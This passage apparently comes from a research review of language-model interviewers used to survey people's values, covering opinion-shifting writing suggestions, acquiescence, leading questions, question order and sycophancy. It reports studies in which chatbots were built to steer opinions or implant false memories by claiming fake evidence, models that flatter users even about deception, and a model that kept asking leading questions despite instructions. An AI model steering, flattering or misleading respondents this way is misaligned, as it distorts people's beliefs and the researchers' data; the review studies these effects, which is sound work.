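In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift.

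The opinions of people who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30% of those who saw them, also moved. These people weren't a random sample, since they had chosen to refuse the model's help. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who refused every suggestion probably started out further from the model's position than average, so selection is less likely to explain their shift.

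The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4. Opinions moved towards the model's side, except in the control group. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards, but Dolan reports that neither reduced the shift.

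It is unclear why the suggestions work, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it. The suggestions may also bring one side's arguments to mind while people are deciding what to say, much as an example answer does. This last explanation fits the results for people who accepted none of the suggestions.

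These experiments were also not interviews, and the researchers deliberately instructed the models to argue for one side. An interviewing model that helps people finish their sentences would normally have no such instruction, but its suggestions could still favour conventional values without anyone intending it, as its example answers might. The experiments measured opinion shifts only in the short term, so how long the shifts last is also unknown.

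Suggested replies are complete answers that the respondent can send with one click. No experiment seems to have tested them in interviews about values. But a row of reply buttons above a text box is in effect a list of options followed by "other", and in Schuman and Scott's experiment people rarely gave an answer outside the list, even when invited to.

### Values cards

A model can also interview someone and then write its interpretation of their answers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built such a process, called moral graph elicitation. They tested it on 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three messages that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider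 in its reply.

The interviewer tries to find out what the person pays attention to when she makes a choice. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to make possible. It can also ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about somebody she admires. GPT-4 then writes a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. A card called "Honest Exchange" includes "openings I can create for my conversation partner" to share what they know. The person can edit the card until she is satisfied.

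In the next stage, participants read short stories by GPT-4 in which an imaginary person moves from one value to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If most say yes, the two values are linked. The finished moral graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers intend such graphs to guide the training of AI systems.

The process produced a card for 97% of participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. The median participant took 15 minutes. The process also scored higher on every relevant question than a comparison in which similar samples wrote and voted on short statements. But the two methods differed in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a model draft the answer.

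A values card is a kind of sentence frame, and the model fills in most of it. The format presupposes that a value is a set of things a person attends to because they matter in themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues defend this definition at length, and a card based on it is more informative than the single word "honesty". But if someone thinks lying is simply forbidden, her card will still describe some further good that the rule serves, even though she may not see the rule that way.

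Some participants began with statements such as "Abortion is murder" and still arrived at a card. The ideological tone of a person's first message did not correlate with how well she later felt the values expressed what she cared about. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the interview got past slogans to something deeper without making people feel manipulated. It could also mean that people approve a well-written card largely regardless of how much it differs from what they first said.

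Another result can be read in the same two ways. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards and asked which values would be wise to apply to the message they had picked. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for that message and 38.3% of the cards written for other messages. This may show that the values apply widely, as the researchers conclude, or that most of the cards were pleasant enough to suit almost any message.

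### What approving a draft shows

A respondent who approves a draft shows that she finds it acceptable, but a researcher usually wants to know whether it says what she would have said, or at least what she would say on reflection. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much an approved draft can differ from what the respondent would say.

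In the main study, 1,501 British adults considered three political proposals. For each one, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the researchers asked people to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited it only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's version to their own, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better.

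A separate group of 10,017 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated both versions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on average. These figures include the writers' edits and exclude cases where writers preferred their own text. Writers also seemed more alike, because the models changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Yet most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

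In a further study of 669 writers, a warning that AI can make opinions seem more extreme also didn't reliably lead people to edit more or choose their own version more often. Röttger and colleagues then had software generate several drafts and select the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but people preferred the draft in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the selected drafts also sounded less clear and confident.

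People may approve a draft because they feel in charge of it. The participants interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in control even while accepting suggestions from an opinionated assistant. One participant disagreed with the assistant's position but accepted a few of its suggestions anyway, partly to explore how it worked. So a respondent may sincerely say that the final text is hers, but that is weak evidence of where its contents came from.

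How much approval tells a researcher depends on how often people would approve a wrong draft. Let q be the share of drafts that are faithful, a the share of faithful drafts that people approve, and b the share of unfaithful drafts that they approve. Then

share of approved drafts that are faithful = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose people approve 95% of faithful drafts. If 92% of drafts are faithful and people approve 20% of the unfaithful ones, they approve 89% of all drafts, and about 2% of the approved drafts are unfaithful. If 60% of drafts are faithful and people approve 80% of the unfaithful ones, they still approve 89% of all drafts, but 36% of the approved drafts are unfaithful. Researchers therefore can't tell from the overall approval rate how many approved drafts are unfaithful. They could estimate how often people approve unfaithful drafts by showing some respondents a draft with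 a deliberate error, such as a value taken from another person's interview, and counting how many object.

The best argument for drafts is that many people recognise a value more easily than they can phrase it. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people aren't used to describing values in terms of what they attend to, and usually offer goals, rules or slogans instead. A person may know how she wants to treat a frightened friend and still be unable to describe it to a stranger. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion against the writer's own paragraph, but she may have understated her opinion there, in which case a more confident draft may be closer to what she thinks.

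This is a good reason to offer drafts, but people need something to compare a draft with to recognize the right one. Choosing the right draft from four plausible ones is stronger evidence of recognition than accepting the only one offered. However, four drafts are also a list of options, and the list can leave out the right answer.

Starting from more of the person's own words also helps. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the distortion was roughly half as large when the model worked from a full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. The British participants had also written theirs down first and mostly preferred the model's version anyway, but having both versions let the researchers see what had changed.

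## Leading questions, hidden assumptions and requests to confirm

A leading question suggests an expected answer, embeds an assumption or judges a reply. An interviewer can get someone to approve its words with a whole values card or with a single line, such as "So privacy matters most to you, is that right?" A language model can ask several such questions in a conversation.

Textbooks on interviewing mostly tell people not to ask leading questions. Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey reviewed the literature in *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions* and found little advice beyond that, so they identified three features that make a question leading: new content, presupposition and evaluation.

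### What makes a question leading

Suppose a respondent says, "I like to work things out on my own before I ask an AI." An interviewer could follow up in these ways:

| Feature | Leading question | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| New content: the interviewer brings in an idea the respondent hasn't mentioned | "Is independence important to you?" | "Can you say more about working things out on your own?" |
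| Presupposition: the question takes for granted something the respondent hasn't said | "What happened to make you distrust AI?" | "Why do you work things out on your own first?" |
| Evaluation: the interviewer judges the answer | "What a wise habit! Do you do anything else like that?" | "Is there anything else you do before you ask an AI?" |

Few people would deny that independence is important to them, so the respondent will probably say yes. An analyst may then count her as valuing independence, although she may simply enjoy puzzles. The question about distrust assumes that she distrusts AI and that some event caused it. When the interviewer praises a "wise habit", she learns what kind of answer will get approval next.

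The rewrites also contain assumptions. "Why do you work things out on your own first?" assumes that she has a reason, but everything else it assumes is something she has already said. Cairns-Lee and colleagues accept that interviewers always influence the interview, and they treat leading as a matter of degree.

They also reject the common advice that open questions are safe and closed ones are not. "Is there anything else about that?" is a yes/no question, but it leaves the respondent free to say anything. Their example of a leading open question comes from a textbook's sample interview about anger. The interviewer asks a woman what the feeling "that you have to let something out" is like, and she replies, "I feel like it has to come out". Nobody can know how she would have answered a different question, but her reply is so close to this one that an analyst shouldn't treat the phrase as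 her own.

### Why people answer instead of objecting

People can deny an ordinary claim by saying "no", but that doesn't reject a presupposition. If an interviewer asks, "Do you still put your family first?", both "yes" and "no" accept that the respondent once did. To reject that assumption, she has to notice it, decide it is wrong, contradict the interviewer and say something the question didn't ask for, which takes much more effort than answering. As Cairns-Lee and colleagues point out, she also has to go along with the assumption for a moment just to understand the question.

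In an illustration of the chat interface used by Guven and colleagues, someone says they were about 20 when they first started thinking about the green transition. The interviewer asks what "specific event or experience" led them to it, which assumes there was one. The illustration doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the question. Many people come to an issue gradually, but most could think of a documentary or a hot summer if pressed. The transcript would then contain a turning point only because the interviewer asked for one. In their experiment, Guven and colleagues told both the human interviewers and the model to avoid leading questions, but an assumption like this is easy to overlook.

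People also often keep their objections to themselves. In *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), five language-model interviewers questioned 450 people about subjects such as obesity and Asian American identity. Respondents who were uncomfortable with a question often didn't tell the interviewer but reported it in the survey afterwards. Simulated respondents were more direct, with replies such as "I don't really want to get into it." Discomfort is different from disagreeing with an assumption, but people may well stay silent about both. If so, a trial run on simulated respondents will make leading questions look easier to resist than they are.

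### Interviewers who lead on purpose

Some researchers want interviewers to challenge the people they interview. *From Doxastic to Epistemic* (Berner-Rodoreda, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2020) places interview styles on a scale from doxastic, where the interviewer tries to understand a person's experiences or behaviour, to epistemic, where the interviewer and interviewee try to build knowledge together. The paper proposes "deliberative interviews", which are closer to a debate and treat the interviewee more as an equal.

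An objection can bring out views that a neutral question would miss. If someone says that an AI should never lie, the interviewer might ask about a lie that would save a life. The answer shows whether the person's rule has exceptions and what they think it is for. A high count of leading questions may therefore be deliberate, so Ivey and colleagues treat their count as a description of an interviewer's style.

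Challenging people's answers makes sense when the aim is to learn how they defend their views and the report lists the objections they heard. It is a poor fit for a survey that counts how many people hold each view. A model might also challenge some views more than others. If it challenges everyone who says that AI should simply obey its user, but accepts "AI should be honest" without question, some people in the first group will back down and the survey will undercount their view.

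### Saying yes to the wrong category

A request to confirm runs into acquiescence, because saying yes is polite and quick and the interviewer may seem to know best.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues measured something close to this in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026; results first released in 2025). In July 2024, 1,803 American adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and education, completed a survey in a chat window. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version with no follow-up questions, one in which a chatbot asked for more detail, or one in which the chatbot asked them to confirm its interpretation.

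In the confirmation version, a model descended from GPT-3 sorted each open answer into a category while the respondent waited. It then told the respondent, for example, that it had interpreted the answer as about the cost of living, and asked, "Is that correct?", and the respondent clicked yes or no. The questions covered the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, and respondents' preferred news source and occupation.

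Afterwards, three human coders sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question into the same categories. Respondents approved far more of the chatbot's choices than the coders did:

| Question | Chatbot's categories that respondents confirmed | Chatbot's categories that coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Is the economy doing well or badly? | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
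| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

If the coders were right, these figures also show how often people accepted a wrong category. Let e be the share of the chatbot's categories that were wrong and r the share that respondents rejected. Even if every rejection was justified, respondents accepted at least this share of the wrong categories:

(e − r) / e

For the reasons people gave for their view of the economy, e is 33% and r is 4%, so respondents accepted at least 88% of the wrong categories. The same calculation gives minimums of 82% for news sources and 80% for the country's most important problem.

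The coders may sometimes have been wrong, however, because only the respondent knows what she meant by a vague one-word answer. The samples were also small enough for the coders' percentages to be off by about 10 points either way. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10–40% of answers, and meanings the coders couldn't see seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. Barari and colleagues attribute the pattern to acquiescence and to the model's tendency to assign a category even when none clearly applied.

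Many of the wrong categories that people accepted were probably close to the right ones. People who rejected a category often picked a related one, such as inflation in place of jobs. The overall popularity of each category was also similar across versions of the survey, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. These small errors may matter more in a study of values, where "privacy" and "time alone" are similar but have quite different implications for how an AI should behave.

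The requests to confirm had no detectable effect on respondents' frustration, satisfaction, or ratings of the survey's quality and ease. It's unclear whether the requests led more people to drop out. There were 88 dropouts with these requests and 43 without follow-ups, but the paper's question-by-question analysis found no increase.

Asking for more detail doubled the average length of the survey to six minutes, slightly lowered people's ratings and led a few more to drop out after the first question. But it also produced more specific answers with better explanations. A designer who considered only respondents' comfort would choose requests to confirm, despite the wrong categories that come with them.

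### Why "is that right?" leads

Suppose a respondent says, "I don't want an AI reading my messages, and I'd like to keep my evenings to myself," and the interviewer replies, "So what matters most to you is privacy, is that right?" This kind of question looks like a way for the interviewer to check its understanding.

"Privacy" is the interviewer's word, and it fits the messages better than the evenings, which may be about rest. "Most" assumes a ranking that the respondent hasn't given. "So" makes the summary sound like it follows from her own words, which makes it awkward to reject. Saying yes also lets the conversation move on without her having to explain herself again.

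In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 200 put privacy first. The model suggests privacy to 180 of them, but also to 120 people who put something else first. Assume that everyone accepts a correct summary and that four in five people accept a wrong one, roughly the rate calculated above for news sources. Then 180 people correctly confirm privacy and 96 wrongly confirm it. Of the 20 people whose concern for privacy the model missed, 4 correct it. The survey therefore counts 280 people, or 28%, as putting privacy first, when the true figure is 20%.

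The error is also hard to see afterwards. In 276 of the 280 transcripts counted under privacy, the respondent explicitly agrees with the summary, which looks like better evidence than an open answer that an analyst had to interpret. Anthropic Interviewer asked a version of the question in both posted transcripts, so it is not a rare slip.

Interviewers have good reason to check what people mean. Barari and colleagues cite research in which human interviewers reduced misunderstandings by clarifying questions and answers with respondents. An interviewer can check without adding a new interpretation by repeating some of the respondent's own words, which Cairns-Lee and colleagues call a clean repeat, and asking whether she would like to add or change anything. The respondent then doesn't have to judge whether "privacy" is close enough to what she meant.

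### False memories after a chatbot interview

A recording of an event makes it easier to tell whether a leading question has misled someone about it. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. Three of the groups then answered 25 yes/no questions, five of which contained a false assumption. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

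One group answered these questions on a web form, and another answered them in a chat with a scripted bot. A third group used a chatbot that asked the same questions and commented on the answers using GPT-4. The control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then answered 25 follow-up questions on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards yes on one of the five false details. Nearly all the participants answered the same questions again a week later.

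| Group | False details accepted straight away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Web form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is a share of the false details, an average of 1.82 out of five per person, though the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users.

The web form and the scripted chatbot didn't differ significantly, so the chat format may have had little effect. At first, the false assumptions misled people more than the comments did. With the scripted chatbot, people accepted 16 percentage points more of the false details than the control group did, and the comments added another 10 points.

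A week later, the control group accepted almost twice as many false details as before, perhaps because the follow-up questions had mentioned them. This increase narrowed the control group's gap with the GPT-4 group from about 26 points to 16. The GPT-4 group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

The researchers designed this chatbot to mislead. When people accepted a false detail, it told them that their answer agreed with the evidence, sometimes praised them and often added more details. When they didn't, it contradicted them. When one participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported seeing one. The extra 10 points therefore come from agreement, contradiction and false claims about evidence together, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

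The robbery experiment is an early result, and no independent replication of it appears to have been published. The same group ran a follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), which the MIT Media Lab presents as part of the same series. In it, 180 people read an article, then some discussed it with a misleading chatbot and others read a misleading summary. Those who used the chatbot had significantly more false recollections.

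The term "false memory" may also be too strong, since someone can lean towards yes on a rating scale without picturing a tattoo. Earlier research suggested that interviewers could make people remember a childhood event that never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a re-analysis of a recent replication of that work, which found that no participant had formed a fully false memory. Some of the yes answers in the robbery experiment may likewise be guesses or acquiescence.

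Chatbots that aren't trying to mislead have done much better. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children a video. A researcher then asked about half of the children questions about the video that ChatGPT had written, and untrained adults questioned the rest. ChatGPT's questions drew out less false information overall, mainly because there were fewer of them; the amount per question did not differ. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses who first gave an account to a carefully managed chatbot remembered more, and more accurately, in a proper interview a week later than witnesses who gave no early account.

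Telling a model not to ask leading questions doesn't guarantee that it will comply. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 never to ask them. In live interviews with simulated children, it still asked more than twice as many questions of discouraged types, including yes/no and suggestive ones, as human professionals did.

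### From memories to values

Chan and colleagues could compare people's answers with the video, but there is no recording of what someone values. Suppose an interviewer asks a respondent whether independence is important to her and praises her when she says yes, and she then talks about independence for the rest of the interview. The transcript could be the same whether she agreed out of politeness, the question helped her recognise something she has long cared about, or it persuaded her.

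The effect is probably weaker on values than on memories of a video, because people have lived with their values for years, whereas the participants watched the robbery once, for two and a half minutes. The chatbot also claimed to have evidence about the robbery, but an interviewer can't plausibly claim to have records of what a person cares about.

On the other hand, people without a settled view on what an AI should do have nothing to check the interviewer's suggestion against. In experiments, writing with an opinionated model also shifted people's opinions, so this kind of steering isn't limited to memory. The robbery experiment is therefore a good reason to expect that false assumptions and approving comments can affect answers about values, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to those answers.

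Researchers could use a similar design to measure the effect without knowing anyone's true values. They could randomly assign people to neutral questions, leading questions from a script, or leading questions from a model that praises the expected answers. A week later, a different interviewer could ask everyone the same neutral question. If the groups differed only during the first interview, the leading questions probably produced little more than polite agreement. If the groups still differed after a week, the questions had changed either what people think of when asked about their values or the values themselves. No published experiment appears to have done this.

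### Praise and agreement

Researchers disagree about whether praise counts as leading. Cairns-Lee and colleagues treat "Exactly right!" as leading because it evaluates the answer. The automated judge in *SparkMe* also counts evaluating a response as leading. Ivey and colleagues score encouraging remarks separately, under support and rapport. On their measure, an interviewer could score well for avoiding leading questions while selectively praising answers.

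Language models often praise and agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with an agreeable model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. The participants were asking for advice about their own conflicts, so they may have wanted reassurance more than interview respondents would.

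In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions, which are closer to what an interviewer asks about. In three experiments with 3,285 people, some participants discussed subjects such as gun control with a chatbot that validated their beliefs, while others talked to one that challenged them or one without special instructions. The researchers conclude that validation risks making people more extreme in their attitudes and overconfident.

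Comparing averages can miss this effect. Suppose half of the respondents support a policy at +1, the other half oppose it at −1, and praise pushes everyone half a point further in the direction they already lean. The average stays at 0, but the distance between the two sides grows from 2 points to 3. A researcher who checked only the average would see no steering, and might then report that the public is more divided than it is.

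Respondents can't be relied on to notice when a model is just agreeing with them. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering models as fair and honest, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. Respondents in Wuttke and colleagues' study rated the AI interviewer as polite, motivating and impartial, but the impartiality rating means little if people can mistake agreement for neutrality.

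Very heavy praise may be easier to spot than moderate praise. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people judge replies with five levels of validation. As validation increased, people at first trusted the AI more and thought it more competent, but both ratings fell when the validation became excessive. Moderate praise could therefore be the bigger problem in an interview, because it raises trust without making people wary.

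No experiment seems to have varied only the amount of praise a language model gives in interviews about values, and Tirumala and colleagues list affirmation among the interviewer behaviours that still need research. Banning all encouragement would have a drawback, since Barari and colleagues note that motivating remarks and feedback have made people more engaged in conventional surveys. An interviewer can encourage someone without judging her answer, for example by saying "Thanks, take your time."

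Praise is most likely to steer answers when it is uneven. If an interviewer says "What a thoughtful answer" when a participant mentions her community and "Okay" when she mentions money, the participant can easily tell which subject to say more about.

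## Question order and the effect of the interview itself

The first question in an interview can change the answers to later ones, even if the interviewer doesn't suggest answers or praise the person being interviewed. In 1948, the American survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked people whether the United States should let reporters from Communist countries come in and send home the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes when this question came first, and about 73% did when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should let American reporters in. Presumably the earlier question made people think about fairness, and they found it awkward to deny the other side a right they had just claimed for their own.

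Hyman and Sheatsley only swapped the order of two questions they had already written. A language-model interviewer writes its later questions in response to earlier answers, so its opening questions can also change what it asks later.

### How an opening sets the track

A question brings some considerations to mind, and the respondent answers with one of them. The interviewer then asks about that answer, which brings similar considerations to mind, and the process repeats.

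Suppose a nurse has three thoughts about AI. It could save her an hour of paperwork a day, it once gave a colleague the wrong dose for a patient, and her teenage son talks to it more than to his friends. One interviewer first asks what she would like AI to do for her, and she mentions the paperwork. It asks what she would do with the extra hour, and she says she would get home in time for dinner. It asks what those dinners mean to her, and she talks about her family. When it finally asks what matters most in how AI develops, she says AI should give people more time for each other.

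Another interviewer opens with "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" and she mentions the wrong dose. It asks what happened, and she describes how a second nurse caught the mistake. It asks what would make such mistakes rarer, and she talks about double-checking. When it then asks what matters most in how AI develops, she says a person should always check the AI's work.

She means both answers, and none of the follow-ups is very leading, because each picks up something she has just said. But a researcher would count her under "time" after the first interview and under "safety" after the second, and her son doesn't come up in either.

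A simple model shows how far an opening can reach. Say an interview has two possible topics, and each new question stays on the current topic with probability s. After t follow-ups, the chance that the interview is on the topic it opened with is

½ + ½(2s − 1)ᵗ

If s is 0.8, this chance falls to 54% by the fifth follow-up, so the opening barely affects which topic comes last. But on average 70% of the six questions are about the opening topic, so the respondent has spent most of the interview thinking about it. An interview guide reduces the imbalance by making the interviewer change topics, but it doesn't stop an earlier answer from influencing a later one.

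A participant in Anthropic's 81,000-person study posted his whole interview as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. He said once that he wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony" when he worked with AI, and the interviewer used the word "conductor" in six of its later messages, including one that asked what had made him feel he was staying in that role. He brought up mental health only at the very end, when the interviewer asked whether it had missed anything. He said a chatbot had encouraged him to dwell on his worries, which left him in a bad state for several days.

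The interviewee came up with the image of the conductor himself, so the interviewer was following textbook advice when it repeated his words. The repetition still made the image more prominent in the interview than he had.

### Five versions of one survey

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language-model interview changes people's answers to ordinary survey questions. The researchers came from Ohio State University, the University of Houston and CloudResearch, a company that recruits people for online studies. In December 2024 they recruited 2,243 American adults. In two closed questions, each with seven options including a neutral one in the middle, participants said how far they agreed that undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they met certain requirements,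 and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups, which went through these steps for each issue:

| Group | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Closed only | Closed question | None |
| Closed, then "why" | Closed question | "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| Closed, then model | Closed question | Follow-up questions from the model |
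| Model, then closed | Open question and follow-ups from the model | Closed question |
| Model only | Open question and follow-ups from the model | None |

Everyone answered both closed questions at the end of the survey, after some items on politics and personality, so the first four groups answered them twice.

The researchers told the model to ask at most three follow-up questions per issue and to avoid asking leading questions or putting words in people's mouths. They also told it to find out how strongly people held their opinions and whether they were open to counter-arguments.

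The interviews produced much fuller answers than the fixed "why" question. People wrote about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs, and gave 0.75 and 0.63 more reasons. But the interviews also affected the closed answers at the end of the survey. Austin and colleagues measured how far each person had moved towards the ends of the scale:

change in extremity = |later answer − midpoint| − |first answer − midpoint|

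Someone who moves from "somewhat agree" to "agree" scores +1, and someone who moves from "disagree" to "somewhat disagree" scores −1. The table compares the two groups that explained a closed answer with the group that only answered closed questions. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Difference from "closed only" | Closed, then "why" | Closed, then model |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed their immigration answer | +6 points (2 to 11) | +13 points (9 to 18) |
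| People who changed their tariff answer | +3 points (−1 to 7) | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Change in extremity, immigration | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Change in extremity, tariffs | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | +0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

An effect of 0.064 is small, equivalent to about six people in a hundred moving one step outwards and nobody else moving. The tariff interval's lower bound of 0.02 may be a misprint for 0.002, because an interval centred on 0.045 that ends at 0.090 should begin near zero.

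On immigration, the fixed "why" question polarised people almost as much as the model did. The gap between the two effects is 0.007, far smaller than the uncertainty in either. Explaining an answer may therefore push people towards the extremes, whoever or whatever asks them to do it. There is stronger evidence that the model made people change their answers more often than the fixed question did. IDEA at The Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a news release about the experiment, gives polarisation figures for the model but not for the fixed question, which makes the model look more responsible than it probably was.

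Before collecting data, Austin and colleagues expected the interviews to make people more moderate, since a model that asks about counter-arguments might get them to consider some. They also planned to compare the spread of closed answers in each group, rather than how each person's answer changed. They reworded the research question after reading more of the literature, so the polarisation result needs to be replicated with the test fixed in advance.

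A simple explanation is that people who have just ticked "agree" and then have to say why will mostly look for reasons to agree. In Tourangeau and Rasinski's account, the next judgement is an average of what comes to mind, and it becomes more extreme because reasons to disagree are missing.

One of the transcripts shows how follow-ups can keep someone defending the same point. A participant strongly disagreed that undocumented immigrants should have a legal way to stay. All three follow-ups asked about requirements, circumstances or exceptions that might matter, and the participant finally replied, "I do not recall China offering me an exception." In the feedback, they complained that the robot seemed to really want immigrants to break the law. Austin and colleagues saw no bias in the interview. Both reactions are understandable, since every question was fair but together they sounded like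 pressure. The polarisation measure couldn't have registered any hardening of this participant's view, because they had started at the end of the scale.

### Interview first or questionnaire first

In the same experiment, people who talked to the model before answering the closed question on immigration were more supportive of a legal route, by 0.35 of a step (0.13 to 0.57), than people in the other groups with a closed question. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation and several times the size of the polarisation effect. There was no such difference on tariffs.

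The model's questions may not account for all of the 0.35. Before the closed question, this group also read a request to summarize their thoughts, which began, "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through". This wording implies that the answer should be a considered opinion, which some people may have taken to mean a more generous one. Another group that read the request without the interview would have separated the two causes.

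The order also changed which reasons people gave. Austin and colleagues compared 41 reasons between the two groups that had both a model interview and a closed question. About nine differed reliably in frequency, when chance alone would produce about two. People in favour of tariffs talked more about domestic production if they had answered the closed question first, and more about protecting jobs if the interview came first. The list of reasons came from the interviews that followed a closed question, so it may have missed some that came up only when the interview was first.

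Whether the interview or the closed questions come first, the earlier part can affect answers to the later one. In a later study of 571 people in Germany, Wuttke and colleagues put a language-model interview about migration before a long set of closed questions, and opened the interview with a broad question. They argue that fixed options can suggest ideas to respondents, and putting the interview first keeps those ideas out of it. But if the German respondents reacted as the Americans did, the interview will have affected some of their later closed answers.

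Respondents in the American experiment all gave their second answers within minutes of their first. Even the slowest group took a median of only 14.5 minutes to finish the whole survey, so the experiment did not test whether the changes lasted until the next day.

### GATE's test for a shift in judgements

Li and colleagues got a more reassuring result in the GATE experiment. They checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's later judgements about articles, stolen bread or e-mail addresses. For each test item, they compared the share of people who said "yes" after answering GPT-4's questions with the share who said "yes" after writing a paragraph about their preferences. When they plotted one share against the other, the points fell around the diagonal, where the two shares are equal.

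The groups were small. About 30 people wrote paragraphs on each topic, and about 90 answered one of the three types of GPT-4 question about articles or about bread. On a single item, the difference between two shares near 50% therefore has a margin of error of about 21 points. Combining many items makes a general shift towards "yes" easier to detect, but a shift on only a few items could easily be missed.

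Opposite shifts would also cancel out. If the questions led 10 of the 90 people to accept a case they would have rejected, and another 10 to reject one they would have accepted, the share would stay the same even though more than a fifth of the group had changed their minds. A yes/no judgement also can't record a move from "agree" to "strongly agree". So polarisation of the kind Austin and colleagues measured could have happened in the GATE experiment without showing up in the graph.

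The comparison group is also a problem, because its members had just spent up to five minutes putting their preferences into words, which is a longer version of the fixed "why" question. If explaining a preference changes it, both groups' preferences may have changed in the same way. A group that judged the test items with no preparation would have been a better baseline.

None of this shows that GATE shifted people's judgements. Someone deciding whether an e-mail address looks valid has little reason to become polarised about it. The result makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but it doesn't rule out small, opposite or shared shifts.

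### Hopes before concerns

Anthropic's interviewer asked all respondents about hopes before concerns. It began with the magic-wand question and a follow-up about the hope behind each wish, then asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. Next, it asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". By then people had described their vision at some length, and the wording encouraged them to start from that vision when thinking of concerns.

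This matters for one of the study's main conclusions, that hopes and fears about AI go together in the same person. For example, 16% of people mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. About 6% mentioned both, three times the roughly 2% expected if the two were unrelated.

Anthropic acknowledges that the question order may have led people to dwell on such tensions and on the positive side of AI, and that people may have put less effort into the later questions. But it argues that the order can't explain everything. If it did, hopes and fears should have gone together about equally often on every subject, but the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.0.

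That argument is weaker than it looks, because an order effect can be stronger for some topics than for others. Someone who has just praised a chatbot's companionship can easily think of dependence next. Someone who has just described building a business with AI may not think of other people losing their jobs. A question about what would be "contrary to your vision" could easily lead more people to pair companionship with dependence than to pair business with job loss.

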